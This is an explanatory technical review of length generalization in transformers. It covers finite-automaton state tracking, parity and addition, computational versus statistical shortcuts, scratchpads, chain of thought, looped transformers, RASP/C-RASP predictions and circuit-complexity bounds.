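# Scratchpads, chain of thought and looped transformers: how extra steps let a model learn a general rule

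## Automata, longer inputs and three ways for a transformer to compute

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It passes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, digits) through a fixed stack of layers. Many exact tasks, such as adding long numbers or following a variable through a program, consist of repeating one small rule for each item in the input. A transformer can fit such a task on short inputs without repeating anything, but it then tends to fail on longer ones. Researchers have mainly tried to fix this by having the model write out its intermediate steps and read them back, or by running the same layers repeatedly. Both methods give the model more steps, but it is less clear whether it then learns the general rule, and whether anyone can confirm that it has or extract the rule from it.

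### One small rule, repeated

The standard formal model of such a process is the finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads symbols one at a time and changes state by a fixed table. Write Q for the set of states, Σ for the set of symbols and q_0 for the starting state. The table is a function δ that takes a state and a symbol and returns a state, and a whole run follows from one equation:

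q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t)

Here σ_t is the t-th symbol and q_t is the state after the machine has read it. This update is the step rule. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) base their analysis in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* on the same equation. (They call this machine a semiautomaton and reserve "automaton" for one with outputs.) The past affects the future only through the current state, and δ is the same at every step, so a table with |Q| × |Σ| entries is enough to compute the answer for inputs of any length. Having the general rule would mean having that table.

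The smallest interesting case is parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. An automaton needs two states to compute it.

| Current state | Next state on reading 0 | Next state on reading 1 |
|---|---|---|
| even | even | odd |
| odd | odd | even |

The machine starts in "even", since it has read no ones yet. On the string 1 0 1 1, the first 1 moves it to odd, the 0 leaves it there, the next 1 moves it back to even, and the last 1 moves it to odd, which is correct because the string has three ones. With 0 for even and 1 for odd, the step rule is exclusive-or, q_t = q_{t−1} ⊕ σ_t. Flipping any single bit of the input flips the answer, so a correct method must use every bit.

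Long addition is the same kind of process if one reads the columns from the right. The state is the carry, 0 or 1, and each symbol is a column of two digits. To add 29 and 57, start with carry 0. The column 9, 7 gives 16, so write 6 and carry 1. The column 2, 5 plus the carry gives 8, so write 8 and carry 0, for a total of 86. There are two states and a hundred possible columns, hence two hundred table entries, however long the numbers are. (The digit written depends on the column as well as the carry. Folding that digit into the state makes twenty states and changes nothing else.)

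Addition is easier to approximate than parity, though. A column that sums to 8 or less carries 0, and one that sums to 10 or more carries 1, whatever came before. Only a column that sums to exactly 9 passes on the carry it receives, and with random digits that happens one time in ten. A method that looked back three columns would get about 99.9% of carries right on random sums without following the general rule. Parity can't be approximated this way, which is one reason it appears so often in this literature.

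These tasks are called state tracking because they require reporting the state reached after a sequence of updates. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts them by the kind of variable assignment they resemble in a program. A program may set x only once, overwrite x with new values, update x from its own old value (x = x + 5), or swap x with y. The carry behaves like an overwritten variable, and parity like one updated from its own old value. Swaps lead to the permutation tasks, where the state is an arrangement of five objects. S5 allows all 120 arrangements and A5 only the 60 even ones. Theorists believe that no fixed number of layers can solve either task once inputs can grow without bound.

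Current models still have trouble with this. The same paper tested Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two versions of GPT-6 on StateBench, a benchmark it introduces. All of them did well on the two easier kinds of assignment, but on self-updates and swaps they fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) suggests that the errors come from composing the updates, since models usually read a single event correctly. It gave ten models five documents, each describing 1,000 room swaps, and had them rely only on their own reasoning. Three models got all five documents right, while five models got one or none right.

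### What a layer does, and why depth stays put

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and each layer updates all of these vectors. A layer has two parts, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes in detail. Attention moves information between positions by adding to each vector a weighted mix of what the vectors at other positions contain. The feed-forward part then transforms each vector separately. In language models, attention only uses the current and earlier positions, so the fourth position can draw on the first four tokens but not the fifth.

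Within a layer, all positions update at the same time. This makes transformers fast to train, but whatever layer 5 computes at position 3 can't reach position 4 until layer 6. The longest chain of operations in which each depends on the one before is therefore about as long as the stack of layers. These layers are part of the trained network, each with its own weights, so a longer input adds positions but no layers. DeepSeek (2026), for example, built its V4-Pro model with 61 layers and a context of one million tokens, and the model applies the same 61 layers whether the input has ten tokens or a million.

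If each layer applied the step rule once, 61 layers would cover 61 symbols. But a transformer can also get the answer without going state by state. For parity, a single attention layer can add up all the ones at once, and the feed-forward part can convert the total to odd or even. Liu and colleagues use the term "shortcut" for a solution like this, whose depth grows more slowly than the input length. This one is correct as long as the feed-forward part has the right answer for every total. If it learned those answers one by one from training data, there will be totals it never saw and may get wrong.

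### Longer inputs as a test

Length generalization means giving correct answers on inputs longer than any seen in training. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (Fan, Du and colleagues, 2024) defines the ideal case as a model that is correct at every length after training only on inputs up to some finite length.

In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) treat length as the number of times the state gets updated. For parity they normally count bits, but they found that the number of ones, which is the number of times the state changes, seemed to matter more for transformers. A string of a thousand zeros and a single 1 has 1,001 bits but changes the state only once.

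Parity shows why length is a useful test. Suppose a model has seen strings with up to 20 ones and has in effect memorized a list: 0 is even, 1 is odd, and so on up to 20. The list and the step rule give identical answers within that range, so testing there can't distinguish them, but a string with 21 ones might. Anil and colleagues saw this kind of hidden difference in practice. They trained networks with the same architecture on the same data to roughly the same loss (the error that training minimizes), but the networks performed very differently on longer strings, depending on settings such as the learning rate and batch size.

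Making the model bigger did not help much either. The same group trained four models, with 244 million to 64 billion parameters, on strings of 10 to 21 bits and tested them on strings of 3 to 40 bits. All four failed in much the same way. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) reviews the wider evidence and finds that scaling laws for a model's loss do not predict its length generalization.

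*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) describes success on longer inputs as a natural test of whether a model has robustly learned the underlying pattern, which seems fair. Fan and colleagues go further and hold that a model that can length-generalize has truly learned the correct algorithm. If "length-generalize" means being right at every length, that is close to true by definition, at least for the model's answers. But an experiment can only test a finite sample of inputs up to some maximum length, and the model may fail just beyond it.

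Another, less obvious problem is that a model can sometimes answer correctly without using the whole input. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) ran into this in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, with a task where the state is a number and each step multiplies it by the next input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. If the state is s and the next two inputs are 10 and 5, the result is (10s + 1) × 5 + 1 = 50s + 6, which leaves remainder 6 whatever s was. Nothing before those two inputs affects the answer, so a model could skip the early part of many such strings and still be correct. Liang and colleagues found a model that succeeded at new lengths while the early states were only weakly recoverable from its internals.

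Failure on longer inputs is also ambiguous. Many transformers attach a number to each position, so a model trained on 40 tokens has had no training on position 60 and might fail there even if it has learned a good rule. Liu and colleagues tested this by randomly shifting the position numbers during training so that they covered the test positions. Accuracy at new lengths improved but remained imperfect, so unfamiliar positions explain some of the failure, and the shortcut probably explains much of the rest.

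### Three places to keep the running state

The baseline is a fixed-depth pass, in which the network runs through its layers once and then gives its answer. The network does not have to represent the running state at any point. The parity shortcut above never does, because it works with a total.

In *Show Your Work* (2021), Nye, Andreassen and colleagues changed the task but not the network. They trained models to write out the intermediate steps of a computation, in a set format, before giving the answer, and called the written steps a scratchpad. Their training text for 29 + 57 has one line that records the digit 6 and a carry of 1, a second line with the digits 8 6 and a carry of 0, and then the result. A language model produces one token per pass, and each token becomes part of the input to the next pass, so writing more steps gives the model more passes. The model can also look up the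 running state in the text instead of having to keep it as numbers inside the network. Nye and colleagues hoped this would keep small errors from building up, since a written carry is either 0 or 1 while an internal value can drift.

Chain of thought is any intermediate text that a model writes and then reads back before answering, including the free-form reasoning of current models. A scratchpad is a chain of thought with a fixed format and training targets for the steps. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes chain of thought as working memory and argues that any sufficiently long chain of serial reasoning in a transformer has to pass through it at some point. It adds that the text may not contain all the relevant reasoning.

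A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly, so depth can grow without new weights. In the version that Fan and colleagues trained, each loop computes

h^(t+1) = B(h^(t) + e)

where e is the embedded input, h^(t) is the set of vectors after t loops (all zeros at the start) and B is the shared block. Adding e back in each time keeps the original input available. The model writes nothing between loops. Its training data contained final answers and the number of loops to run for each example, with no targets for the steps.

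The following sketch shows 1 0 1 1 under each arrangement, supposing that the scratchpad and the loop each take one step per bit.

```
One pass     1 0 1 1 → [layer 1] → [layer 2] → ... → [layer L] → odd
             running state: possibly nowhere

Scratchpad   1 0 1 1                → [all layers] → odd
             1 0 1 1 odd            → [all layers] → odd
             1 0 1 1 odd odd        → [all layers] → even
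             1 0 1 1 odd odd even   → [all layers] → odd
             running state: in the text

Looped       1 0 1 1 → [block] → [block] → [block] → [block] → odd
             running state: in the vectors passed between loops
```

Anyone can read the state off a scratchpad, though the answer may not depend on what the model wrote. With a looped model, one has to decode the state from vectors, and it helps to know which states to look for. Fan and colleagues use a small program to show that n loops are enough to compute the parity of n bits. Each loop shifts the input one place to the right and combines the bit that arrives at the answer position with the running result, so the last bit is processed first. On 1 0 1 1, the running result is therefore odd, even, even, odd, while a left-to-right run gives odd, odd, even, odd. Both repeat the same correct rule, but someone who checked the loop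 against the left-to-right states would wrongly conclude that it had failed at the second step. One loop also doesn't have to match one step of the task, as Liang and colleagues point out, because each loop updates every position at once.

### Why the tasks are so artificial

Most of the evidence comes from tasks like these, often with models that are tiny by commercial standards (the main ones in Liang and colleagues' study share a block of three layers). These tasks are useful because the experimenter chose the rule and can check whether a network learned it, whereas nobody has a comparable rule for writing a good summary of a news article. If someone claims to have recovered the step rule for parity from a trained network, we can check the claim by comparing four table entries. For finite automata in general, efficient algorithms can decide whether two automata agree on every string of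 every length.

Running an automaton also produces its true intermediate states. Liang and colleagues trained their models on final answers alone and could still compare what they decoded after each loop with the correct state. Knowing these states does not make the rule easy to find in the weights, however. Liu and colleagues recommend automata as test cases for reverse engineering, but report that in preliminary attempts they could interpret only a small number of simple models.

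*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* offers some evidence of how relevant parity is to real work. It examines CruxEval, a benchmark of Python functions with known inputs and outputs, and counts the steps in each function at which changing a variable's value could affect the final output. In parity, a change at any step could affect it. The Python functions form one cluster at very high values and another at very low values, with a spread in between, so some ordinary code resembles parity in this respect, but much of it does not.

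## How one fixed-depth pass fits an automaton without iterating its rule

Liu and colleagues define a shortcut formally as a family of networks, one for each input length T. Each network gives the correct state after every symbol, and the depth D(T) satisfies

D(T) / T → 0 as T grows

A depth of log T qualifies, and so does a constant, but T/2 does not. This condition alone allows some useless solutions, such as a constant-depth network that stores the answer for every possible input. For bit strings of length 100, it would have to store about 10^30 answers. Liu and colleagues therefore look for shortcuts whose width also grows at most polynomially with the input length.

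### Composing the updates in a tree

Any input symbol amounts to a function that sends each possible current state to a next state. In parity, reading a 1 is the function "flip" and reading a 0 is the function "keep". Two functions in a row make a third, so flip followed by flip is keep. The grouping doesn't matter as long as the order stays the same, which means that a network can combine neighbouring pairs all at once, then pairs of pairs, and so on. Eight bits take three levels:

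```
bits       1     0     1     1     0     0     1     0
updates   flip  keep  flip  flip  keep  keep  flip  keep
level 1      flip        keep        keep        flip
level 2            flip                    flip
level 3                        keep
```

The whole string amounts to "keep", so a machine that starts in "even" ends in "even", which is right for four ones. Doubling the length adds only one level. A thousand symbols need 10 levels and a million need 20. (The sketch gives only the last state. To get the state after every symbol, the network does the same for each prefix of the input in parallel.)

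The same method works for automata other than parity. For an automaton with |Q| states, an update is a list that gives the next state for each possible current state, and combining two updates means looking up the entries of one list in the other. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can simulate every finite automaton this way, with depth proportional to log T and a feed-forward width of about |Q|². This includes S5, where the order of the updates matters.

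Most of the intermediate results in such a network describe how a group of bits changes the machine's state, not which state the machine is in at that point. For example, the "keep" for the third and fourth bits means that those two bits together leave the state unchanged, whatever it was before them.

### Counting, and which automata allow constant depth

Parity doesn't need the tree. An attention head that gives equal weight to every position up to its own returns the average of the bits so far, which is 3/4 for 1 0 1 1. That average and the position, 4, determine that there are three 1s, and the feed-forward part turns this count into "odd". This takes one layer at any length.

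Liu and colleagues show that constant depth is also enough for every solvable automaton, a surprisingly large class. Their proof uses the Krohn–Rhodes theorem of 1965 to break the automaton into simple parts, a bit like factoring a whole number into primes. Roughly, an automaton is solvable if it needs only counters that wrap around and memory units that hold the last value written to them. Parity is a counter that wraps around at two. The carry in long addition is a memory unit, which every column overwrites unless its digits sum to 9. An attention head can read this memory by finding the latest column whose digits don't sum to 9.

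In one of their examples, a walker on a circular track obeys two commands, "advance" and "reverse", where "reverse" only changes the direction the walker faces. The order of the commands matters, so counting each kind of command isn't enough. But a counter that tracks the reversals and wraps around at two gives the direction after every command, and a second counter can then add the forward moves and subtract the backward ones. On a track with four places, the commands advance, advance, reverse, advance, reverse, advance give moves of +1, +1, −1 and +1, so the walker ends two places from the start. Two rounds of counting are enough for a list of commands of any length.

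The guaranteed depth doesn't depend on T, but it grows roughly with the square of the number of states, and the widths can grow exponentially or faster. Some automata need much smaller networks. For a walker on a straight line with a wall at each end, Liu and colleagues found a two-layer solution that works for any length and any number of places. The guarantee doesn't cover automata whose updates contain a group like A5 or S5. For these, constant depth is impossible unless a standard conjecture about circuits is false.

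### What training finds

These theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. To test whether it does, Liu and colleagues trained transformers similar to GPT-2, with 1 to 16 layers, to simulate 19 automata on random sequences of 100 symbols. The models had to output the state after every symbol. They saw at most a million sequences, far too few to memorize the task.

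For each of the 19 automata, including A5 and S5, at least one model scored over 99% on new test data of the same kind as its training data. The harder automata needed deeper networks. Success on A5 and S5 doesn't conflict with the limit on constant depth, because a tree over 100 symbols has only seven levels and the deepest networks had 16 layers.

These figures are for the best of 20 runs, which is a fair way to ask whether training can find a shortcut at all but says little about how often it does. Training was in fact unstable. Runs with the same settings differed widely, and some models lost accuracy as training went on. The results also relied on generous training data. When the researchers hid more and more of the states in the S5 data, the transformers started to fail. An LSTM did not. (An LSTM is an older, recurrent kind of network, which reads one symbol at a time and applies the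 same weights at each step.)

It is less clear which shortcuts the models had learned. Liu and colleagues do not claim that the trained networks match their constructions, but they found attention heads that spread their weight evenly, as counting requires. In the two-wall task, they also found heads that picked out the last time the walker was at a wall, as their two-layer solution does.

### Why a count that never came up goes wrong

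The same models did much worse when the test strings differed from the training strings. In the parity training data, each bit was a 1 with probability one half. When Liu and colleagues raised or lowered that probability in the test strings, accuracy fell, and a breakdown by number of ones suggested that unfamiliar counts were the cause. Accuracy also dropped sharply on strings longer than those in training, both for parity and for a task with nested brackets. The LSTM stayed perfect in all these tests, as did a transformer trained to write its steps.

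A small example shows what can go wrong. In the theoretical constructions, the feed-forward part adds up simple pieces, each of which is flat up to some point and then rises or falls in a straight line. Suppose the training strings have at most four ones. The following function fits them perfectly, if c is the count and an output above 1/2 means "odd":

f(c) = c − 2·max(0, c−1) + 2·max(0, c−2) − 2·max(0, c−3)

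| Number of ones | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(c) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Model's answer | even | odd | even | odd | even | even | even | even |
| Correct answer | even | odd | even | odd | even | odd | even | odd |

The zigzag needs a new bend for each new count. To get five right, the function needs the term 2·max(0, c−4), but that term is zero on the training data, so the model can fit the data without learning it. Without that term, the model answers "even" for every count from five up and is right half the time. For the same reason, the feed-forward layer in the general construction has to get wider as T grows. Liu and colleagues note that a periodic function such as a sine would remove the problem, but standard transformers don't have one.

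This can happen even with strings of the same length as those in training. Only about one in 25,000 random 100-bit strings has 70 or more ones, so training on random strings gives a model hardly any examples like a string of 90 ones and 10 zeros.

The tree should fail for a different reason. Its intermediate values are "flip" and "keep" at any length, so longer inputs don't produce new ones. But a tree with seven levels covers at most 128 symbols, and a trained network can't add a level.

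### Two meanings of "shortcut"

Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as a computation that takes fewer sequential steps than the obvious method. It can be correct on every input of the length it was built for. In most of machine learning, "shortcut" instead means a statistical pattern that happens to predict the right answer in the training data but is not what anyone wanted the model to learn.

They link computational and statistical shortcuts by arguing that a computational shortcut a model has only partly learned can also be a statistical one. A network that counts uses a total, which is not a state of the automaton, so it depends on which totals its training data covered. A recurrent network that keeps only the state avoids this problem because it encounters every state and symbol even in short strings.

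A transformer can see every entry in the table of the step rule during training and still fail when the input is longer. In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, Shintani (2026) trained a model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, which together use all 200 combinations of two digits and a carry. The model wrote its answers from the highest digit down, so it had to work out the carries from the lower digits before writing those digits. It got 92% of the two-digit sums right, but only 0.08% when the same sums appeared with an extra zero in front of each number (049+007 instead of 49+07).

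Adding the padded sums to the training data raised accuracy on them to 44%, but accuracy on real three-digit sums without a carry into the hundreds stayed at zero. Part of the reason is that two numbers below 100 add up to at most 198, so in training the hundreds digit of the answer was always 0 or 1 and equal to the carry. Shintani found that the model had learned to treat that digit as a carry. This is a shortcut in the statistical sense, and no training example could expose it. The network had only one layer and vectors of 16 numbers, so larger models may behave differently.

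### Tasks that a single pass learns in a general way

Some tasks do carry over to longer inputs. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "count", in which the prompt contains two numbers, such as 2 and 5, and the model has to write 2 3 4 5 and stop. A simple general method is to look up the two numbers in the prompt, look at the last number written, stop if it equals the upper limit, and otherwise write the next number. This method doesn't depend on the length, and the same transformer weights could carry it out for any range of numbers the model has learned. Models trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers were nearly perfect on sequences of 100.

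Zhou and colleagues predict which tasks behave like this using RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror a transformer's. A program can transform each position separately or gather information from earlier positions, as attention does, but it can't contain a loop. Their restricted version, RASP-L, omits operations that a transformer could represent but probably wouldn't learn. Numbers must be small integers. A program can compare positions or shift them by one, but it can't do other arithmetic on them, such as finding the middle of the input.

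Their conjecture is that a transformer will probably length-generalize on a task under three conditions. A single transformer must be able to do the task at every length, a short RASP-L program must exist for it, and the training data must be varied enough that no shorter program fits it while being wrong elsewhere. Behind this is the idea that training tends to find the shortest RASP-L program that fits the data. Zhou and colleagues present it as a tool for prediction and do not claim that the trained weights match the program. They tested seven tasks:

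| Task | Short RASP-L program? | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | yes | nearly perfect at 100 after training up to 50 |
| Find the most frequent symbol | yes | median accuracy of 50% at 60 after training up to only 10 |
| Copy a string without repeated symbols | yes | perfect at 50 after training up to 40 |
| Sort numbers | yes | strong at 50 after training up to 35 or more |
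| Copy a string with repeated symbols | no | fails |
| Add two numbers | no | no better than chance 5 tokens past the training length |
| Parity | no | no better than chance 5 tokens past the training length |

The output format helps the model on some of the tasks it succeeds at. In counting, copying and sorting, the model writes its answer one token at a time and can look back at it, so the last number written serves as a running state. Finding the most frequent symbol tests a single pass more directly, since the answer is one token.

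Parity fails because the program would have to add up all the bits and test whether the sum is even, which RASP-L cannot do for arbitrarily large sums. The training data also matters, since the model did not generalize at all when every training example of the counting task had the same length.

This conjecture's weak point is the phrase "no short program". RASP-L has no complete formal definition, so "no" in the table means that Zhou and colleagues couldn't find a program, not that they proved none exists.

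### C-RASP and the guarantee behind it

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaced RASP-L with C-RASP, a language precise enough for proofs (the C stands for counting). A C-RASP program can check which symbol is at a position, count the earlier positions where some condition holds, add, subtract and compare counts, and combine conditions with "and" and "not". To test whether a string has more ones than zeros, it compares two counts. To test whether brackets balance, it checks that the string has as many closing as opening brackets, and that the number of positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones so far is zero. No finite automaton can check balanced brackets at every depth, because it would need a state for each depth, yet transformers do length-generalize on this task.

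Parity has no C-RASP program. A program can ask whether the number of ones equals 4, but it can't divide by two, so it would have to list the even numbers one by one:

(#1 = 0) or (#1 = 2) or (#1 = 4) or ...

That list never ends, and Huang and colleagues prove that no better program exists. They prove the same for the memory unit, where the answer is the last value written. The last write could be any distance back, but in their model of attention, position can only help a head focus on a neighbourhood of fixed size or spread its weight over a regular pattern.

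Parity and the memory unit are the kinds of component that make constant-depth shortcuts possible in the Krohn–Rhodes construction. So the existence of a shallow solution for an automaton at each input length is weak evidence that a transformer will learn one that extends to longer inputs.

Huang and colleagues also prove a guarantee for an idealized learner. For each n, the learner looks at all inputs up to length n/2 and picks the simplest transformer that gets them all right, using a measure of simplicity that includes depth, precision and weight size. If the task has a C-RASP program, then once n is large enough, the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs up to length n. This is because only finitely many different algorithms are simple enough to be candidates. Each wrong one makes a mistake at some length, and once the learner has seen inputs that long, only correct ones are left.

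If no transformer of bounded complexity can do a task at every length, the learner has to keep choosing more complex ones as the length grows. Copying arbitrary strings is one such task. Huang and colleagues show that in a transformer of bounded complexity, the first N symbols can influence later computation only through an amount of information proportional to log N, which is far too little to reproduce N arbitrary symbols. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) points out that one can still build a transformer that copies strings of any one fixed length.

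Real training doesn't search for the simplest network or see every short input, so the guarantee needs experimental support. Huang and colleagues trained models on inputs up to length 50 and tested them on lengths 101 to 150. On eight algorithmic tasks, the results matched C-RASP's predictions. They also tested 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a finite automaton can recognize. The models generalized on the 13 languages for which the researchers had found C-RASP programs and failed on the other four. The researchers chose their training settings partly by performance on lengths up to 100, so the successes show that some setting works, but not that a typical one does.

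### Tests from 2026

C-RASP has since become the standard formalism for studying what transformers of this kind can do, according to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026). The broadest test so far is in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, by Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026). They found an algorithm that decides whether a regular language has a C-RASP program, so the prediction no longer depends on how good someone is at writing one. The algorithm's running time is polynomial in the number of distinct updates that strings can produce, which can be much larger than the number of states.

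They then trained models on 125 regular languages with strings up to length 50 and tested them up to length 500. Models stayed close to perfect on the languages with a C-RASP program, but on the others their accuracy collapsed soon after the training length. As predicted, transformers also generalize very differently on two languages that look almost the same, one with strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa and the other with strings built from ab and aabb.

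Yang and colleagues chose the settings for each language by accuracy on the longest inputs, tried up to 1,000 random starting points to get five models that fit the training lengths perfectly, and plotted the best of these. The failures are therefore more convincing than the successes, because if even the best model fails on a language, this kind of training probably can't produce one that handles it, while a success shows only that training sometimes finds a good solution. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) adds some evidence from inside the models, finding that transformers that length-generalize on synthetic tasks often do implement simple RASP programs.

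Suppose the task is to accept strings with an even number of ones, but at most 2k of them. The list above then ends after k+1 items, so a C-RASP program exists. In practice, transformers still fail to generalize, even for moderate k, which looked like a counterexample to the link between C-RASP programs and generalization. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, explain the failure by the size of the program. They prove that in the fragments of C-RASP they study, no program for the task is much shorter than the list. By contrast, checking that a string has more than k ones takes a single comparison, whose length grows only with the number of digits in k.

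They also prove that the number of training examples needed is at most exponential in the size of the program. This bound is polynomial in k for the simple threshold but exponential in k for bounded parity. Their experiments fit this pattern. On strings two to three times as long as those in training, models got at least 93.8% right on the threshold task for every k up to 64. On bounded parity, their accuracy fell from 93.1% at k = 4 to 84.2% at k = 8 and 74.2% at k = 64.

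The exponential figure is only an upper bound, so it does not prove that parity needs that many examples. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) also gives only an upper bound, in this case on the error of a trained transformer on ordinary parity. The bound grows exponentially with the length of the string if the model answers in a single pass, but only linearly if it writes out intermediate steps.

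*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* proves that no algorithm can take the size of a C-RASP program and compute how long the training strings must be to guarantee success at every length, even for programs with only two layers. The paper gives a bound for a smaller class, equivalent to fixed-precision transformers, but the training strings may have to be exponentially long. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) also works with fixed-precision transformers because C-RASP is too broad for bounds of this kind.

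Even on an easy task, two models with the same training can learn different methods. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort 16 numbers, changing only the random starting weights. All the models they compared sorted perfectly at that length. But when they removed the second attention layer, some models still sorted perfectly and the rest failed completely. The models that needed both layers generalized almost perfectly to longer lists, and those that used only the first did not.

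The difference seems to come from numbers that lie close together. In a sorted list of 16 numbers between 1 and 512, neighbours are about 30 apart on average, but in a list of 256 they are only about 2 apart. The models that relied on one attention layer could not sort a run of consecutive numbers even when the list was short. Such lists are so rare in random training data that the failure didn't show up in their accuracy.

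Sorting has a one-line RASP-L program, so this fits the conjecture poorly. It doesn't refute the conjecture, because Gatmiry and colleagues trained on a single length and the conjecture requires varied data. Using more layers doesn't always help, either. When they trained models to find the smallest number in a list, those that used only one attention layer generalized better.

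## What writing or looping adds to a transformer's computing power

Liu and colleagues' limit on constant-depth shortcuts for S5 and A5 depends on a conjecture about circuits. Most of the theorems about what written steps and loops add to a transformer's computing power depend on the same conjecture or a closely related one.

### Circuits with a fixed number of levels

A Boolean circuit computes its output from input bits through gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate flips a single input. The circuit's size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so handling every input length takes a family of circuits, one for each length n. The question is how fast their size and depth must grow with n. *On the Expressive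 Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) considers circuits better than grammars or automata for measuring what transformers can compute, because a transformer also computes in parallel through a fixed number of layers.

The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve under certain conditions. The number of gates may grow at most polynomially with n, gates may take any number of inputs, and the circuit may also use MAJORITY gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. Parity is in TC0. Adding some constant inputs to a majority gate makes it test whether at least k of the bits are 1, and a string of four bits has an odd number of ones if

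(at least 1 and not at least 2) or (at least 3 and not at least 4)

Longer strings need a longer list but not a deeper circuit. Without majority gates, the class shrinks to AC0, which does not contain parity. Theorists proved that parity is outside AC0 in the 1980s, without relying on any unproven conjecture.

In NC1, each gate takes at most two inputs, but the depth can grow in proportion to log n. Every finite automaton fits in NC1, because the tree of updates has about log n levels and a circuit of fixed size can combine two updates. NC1 contains all of TC0, and theorists believe it contains more, but nobody has proved this. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that TC0 might even equal P, the class of all problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

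### Why five objects are enough

David Barrington proved in 1986 that tracking S5 is as hard as any problem in NC1. Constant-depth circuits can translate any NC1 problem into a sequence of permutations that returns the five objects to their starting order exactly when the answer is yes. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) builds on this theorem.

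"Do nothing" stands for false, and a permutation that moves all five objects in a cycle stands for true. To compute "a and b", the sequence carries out a, then b, then undoes a, then undoes b. If either is "do nothing", the other cancels out. If both are cycles and their order matters, a permutation is left over. With five objects, the cycles can be chosen so that the leftover is again a cycle of all five, which can stand for true in the next gate. In solvable groups, the leftover is always "do nothing" after a fixed number of levels. Each level of gates makes the sequence four times as long, so a circuit of depth log₂ n becomes about n² permutations, which is polynomial.

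If a TC0 circuit could track S5, TC0 would contain all of NC1, and the two classes would be the same. This also holds for A5, since a cycle of five objects is an even permutation.

### What a single pass can compute

What a fixed-depth transformer can compute in one pass depends on how precisely it stores numbers. If the number of bits per value grows like log n, enough to hold a count up to n, then everything the pass can compute is in TC0. The proofs turn each layer into a constant-depth circuit, using majority gates to compute attention's averages, and stack these circuits. Because the number of layers is fixed, the total depth stays constant. So no such pass can track S5 or A5 at every length unless TC0 = NC1.

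With a constant number of bits of precision, a single forward pass stays within AC0, so it can't even compute parity for every input length. Li and colleagues regard this as the more realistic bound because real hardware uses 16- or 32-bit numbers and rounds after each operation.

Both bounds concern inputs of unlimited length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) show in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough to recognize any regular language, including S5, on strings of up to n symbols. By this formula, the 61 layers of DeepSeek's V4-Pro would be enough for up to 16,384 symbols. The construction uses an idealized form of attention and weights that depend on the maximum length, but it means a deep model could in principle handle S5 at lengths that matter in practice.

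### Written steps

In an earlier paper, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal studied how a transformer's computing power depends on the number of tokens it can write before it answers.

Letting a transformer write about log n tokens before answering, where n is the input length, adds almost nothing to its computing power. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer limited to this many tokens can solve only problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n, and Li and colleagues tightened this bound to the circuit class TC0. The added power is so small because there are few possible transcripts. For an input of 1,000 bits, log₂ n is about 10, and 10 tokens from a vocabulary of two symbols allow only 1,024 transcripts. A circuit can check them all at once, find the one in which every token matches what the transformer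 would have written, and take the answer from it. With 1,000 tokens, there are 2^1000 possible transcripts, far too many to check this way.

A transformer can simulate every finite automaton, including S5, with a number of steps proportional to n. At each step, it looks up the last state it wrote and the next symbol, applies the automaton's transition table, and writes the new state. Li and colleagues prove more generally that T written steps are enough to evaluate any circuit with T gates, even at constant precision. Each step writes the value of one gate, and the position encoding stores the type of the next gate and where to find its inputs. The values a gate needs are already in the text, so a few layers can compute it however deep it lies in the circuit.

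Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers with polynomially many steps can solve exactly the problems in P, using the same weights for every input length. Li and colleagues get a larger class, P/poly, because they allow a different network for each length. This difference matters for general rules because a family of separate networks can have answers built in for each length. P/poly even contains some problems that no computer program can solve.

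Their proof has a transformer simulate a Turing machine, the standard model of a general computer. A Turing machine is a finite automaton with an unlimited tape, which it can read, overwrite and move along one cell at a time. The transformer can't overwrite earlier tokens, so each new token records what the machine writes and which way it moves. To read the current cell, the transformer adds up all the moves so far to get the machine's position, finds the last time the machine was there, and looks up what it wrote.

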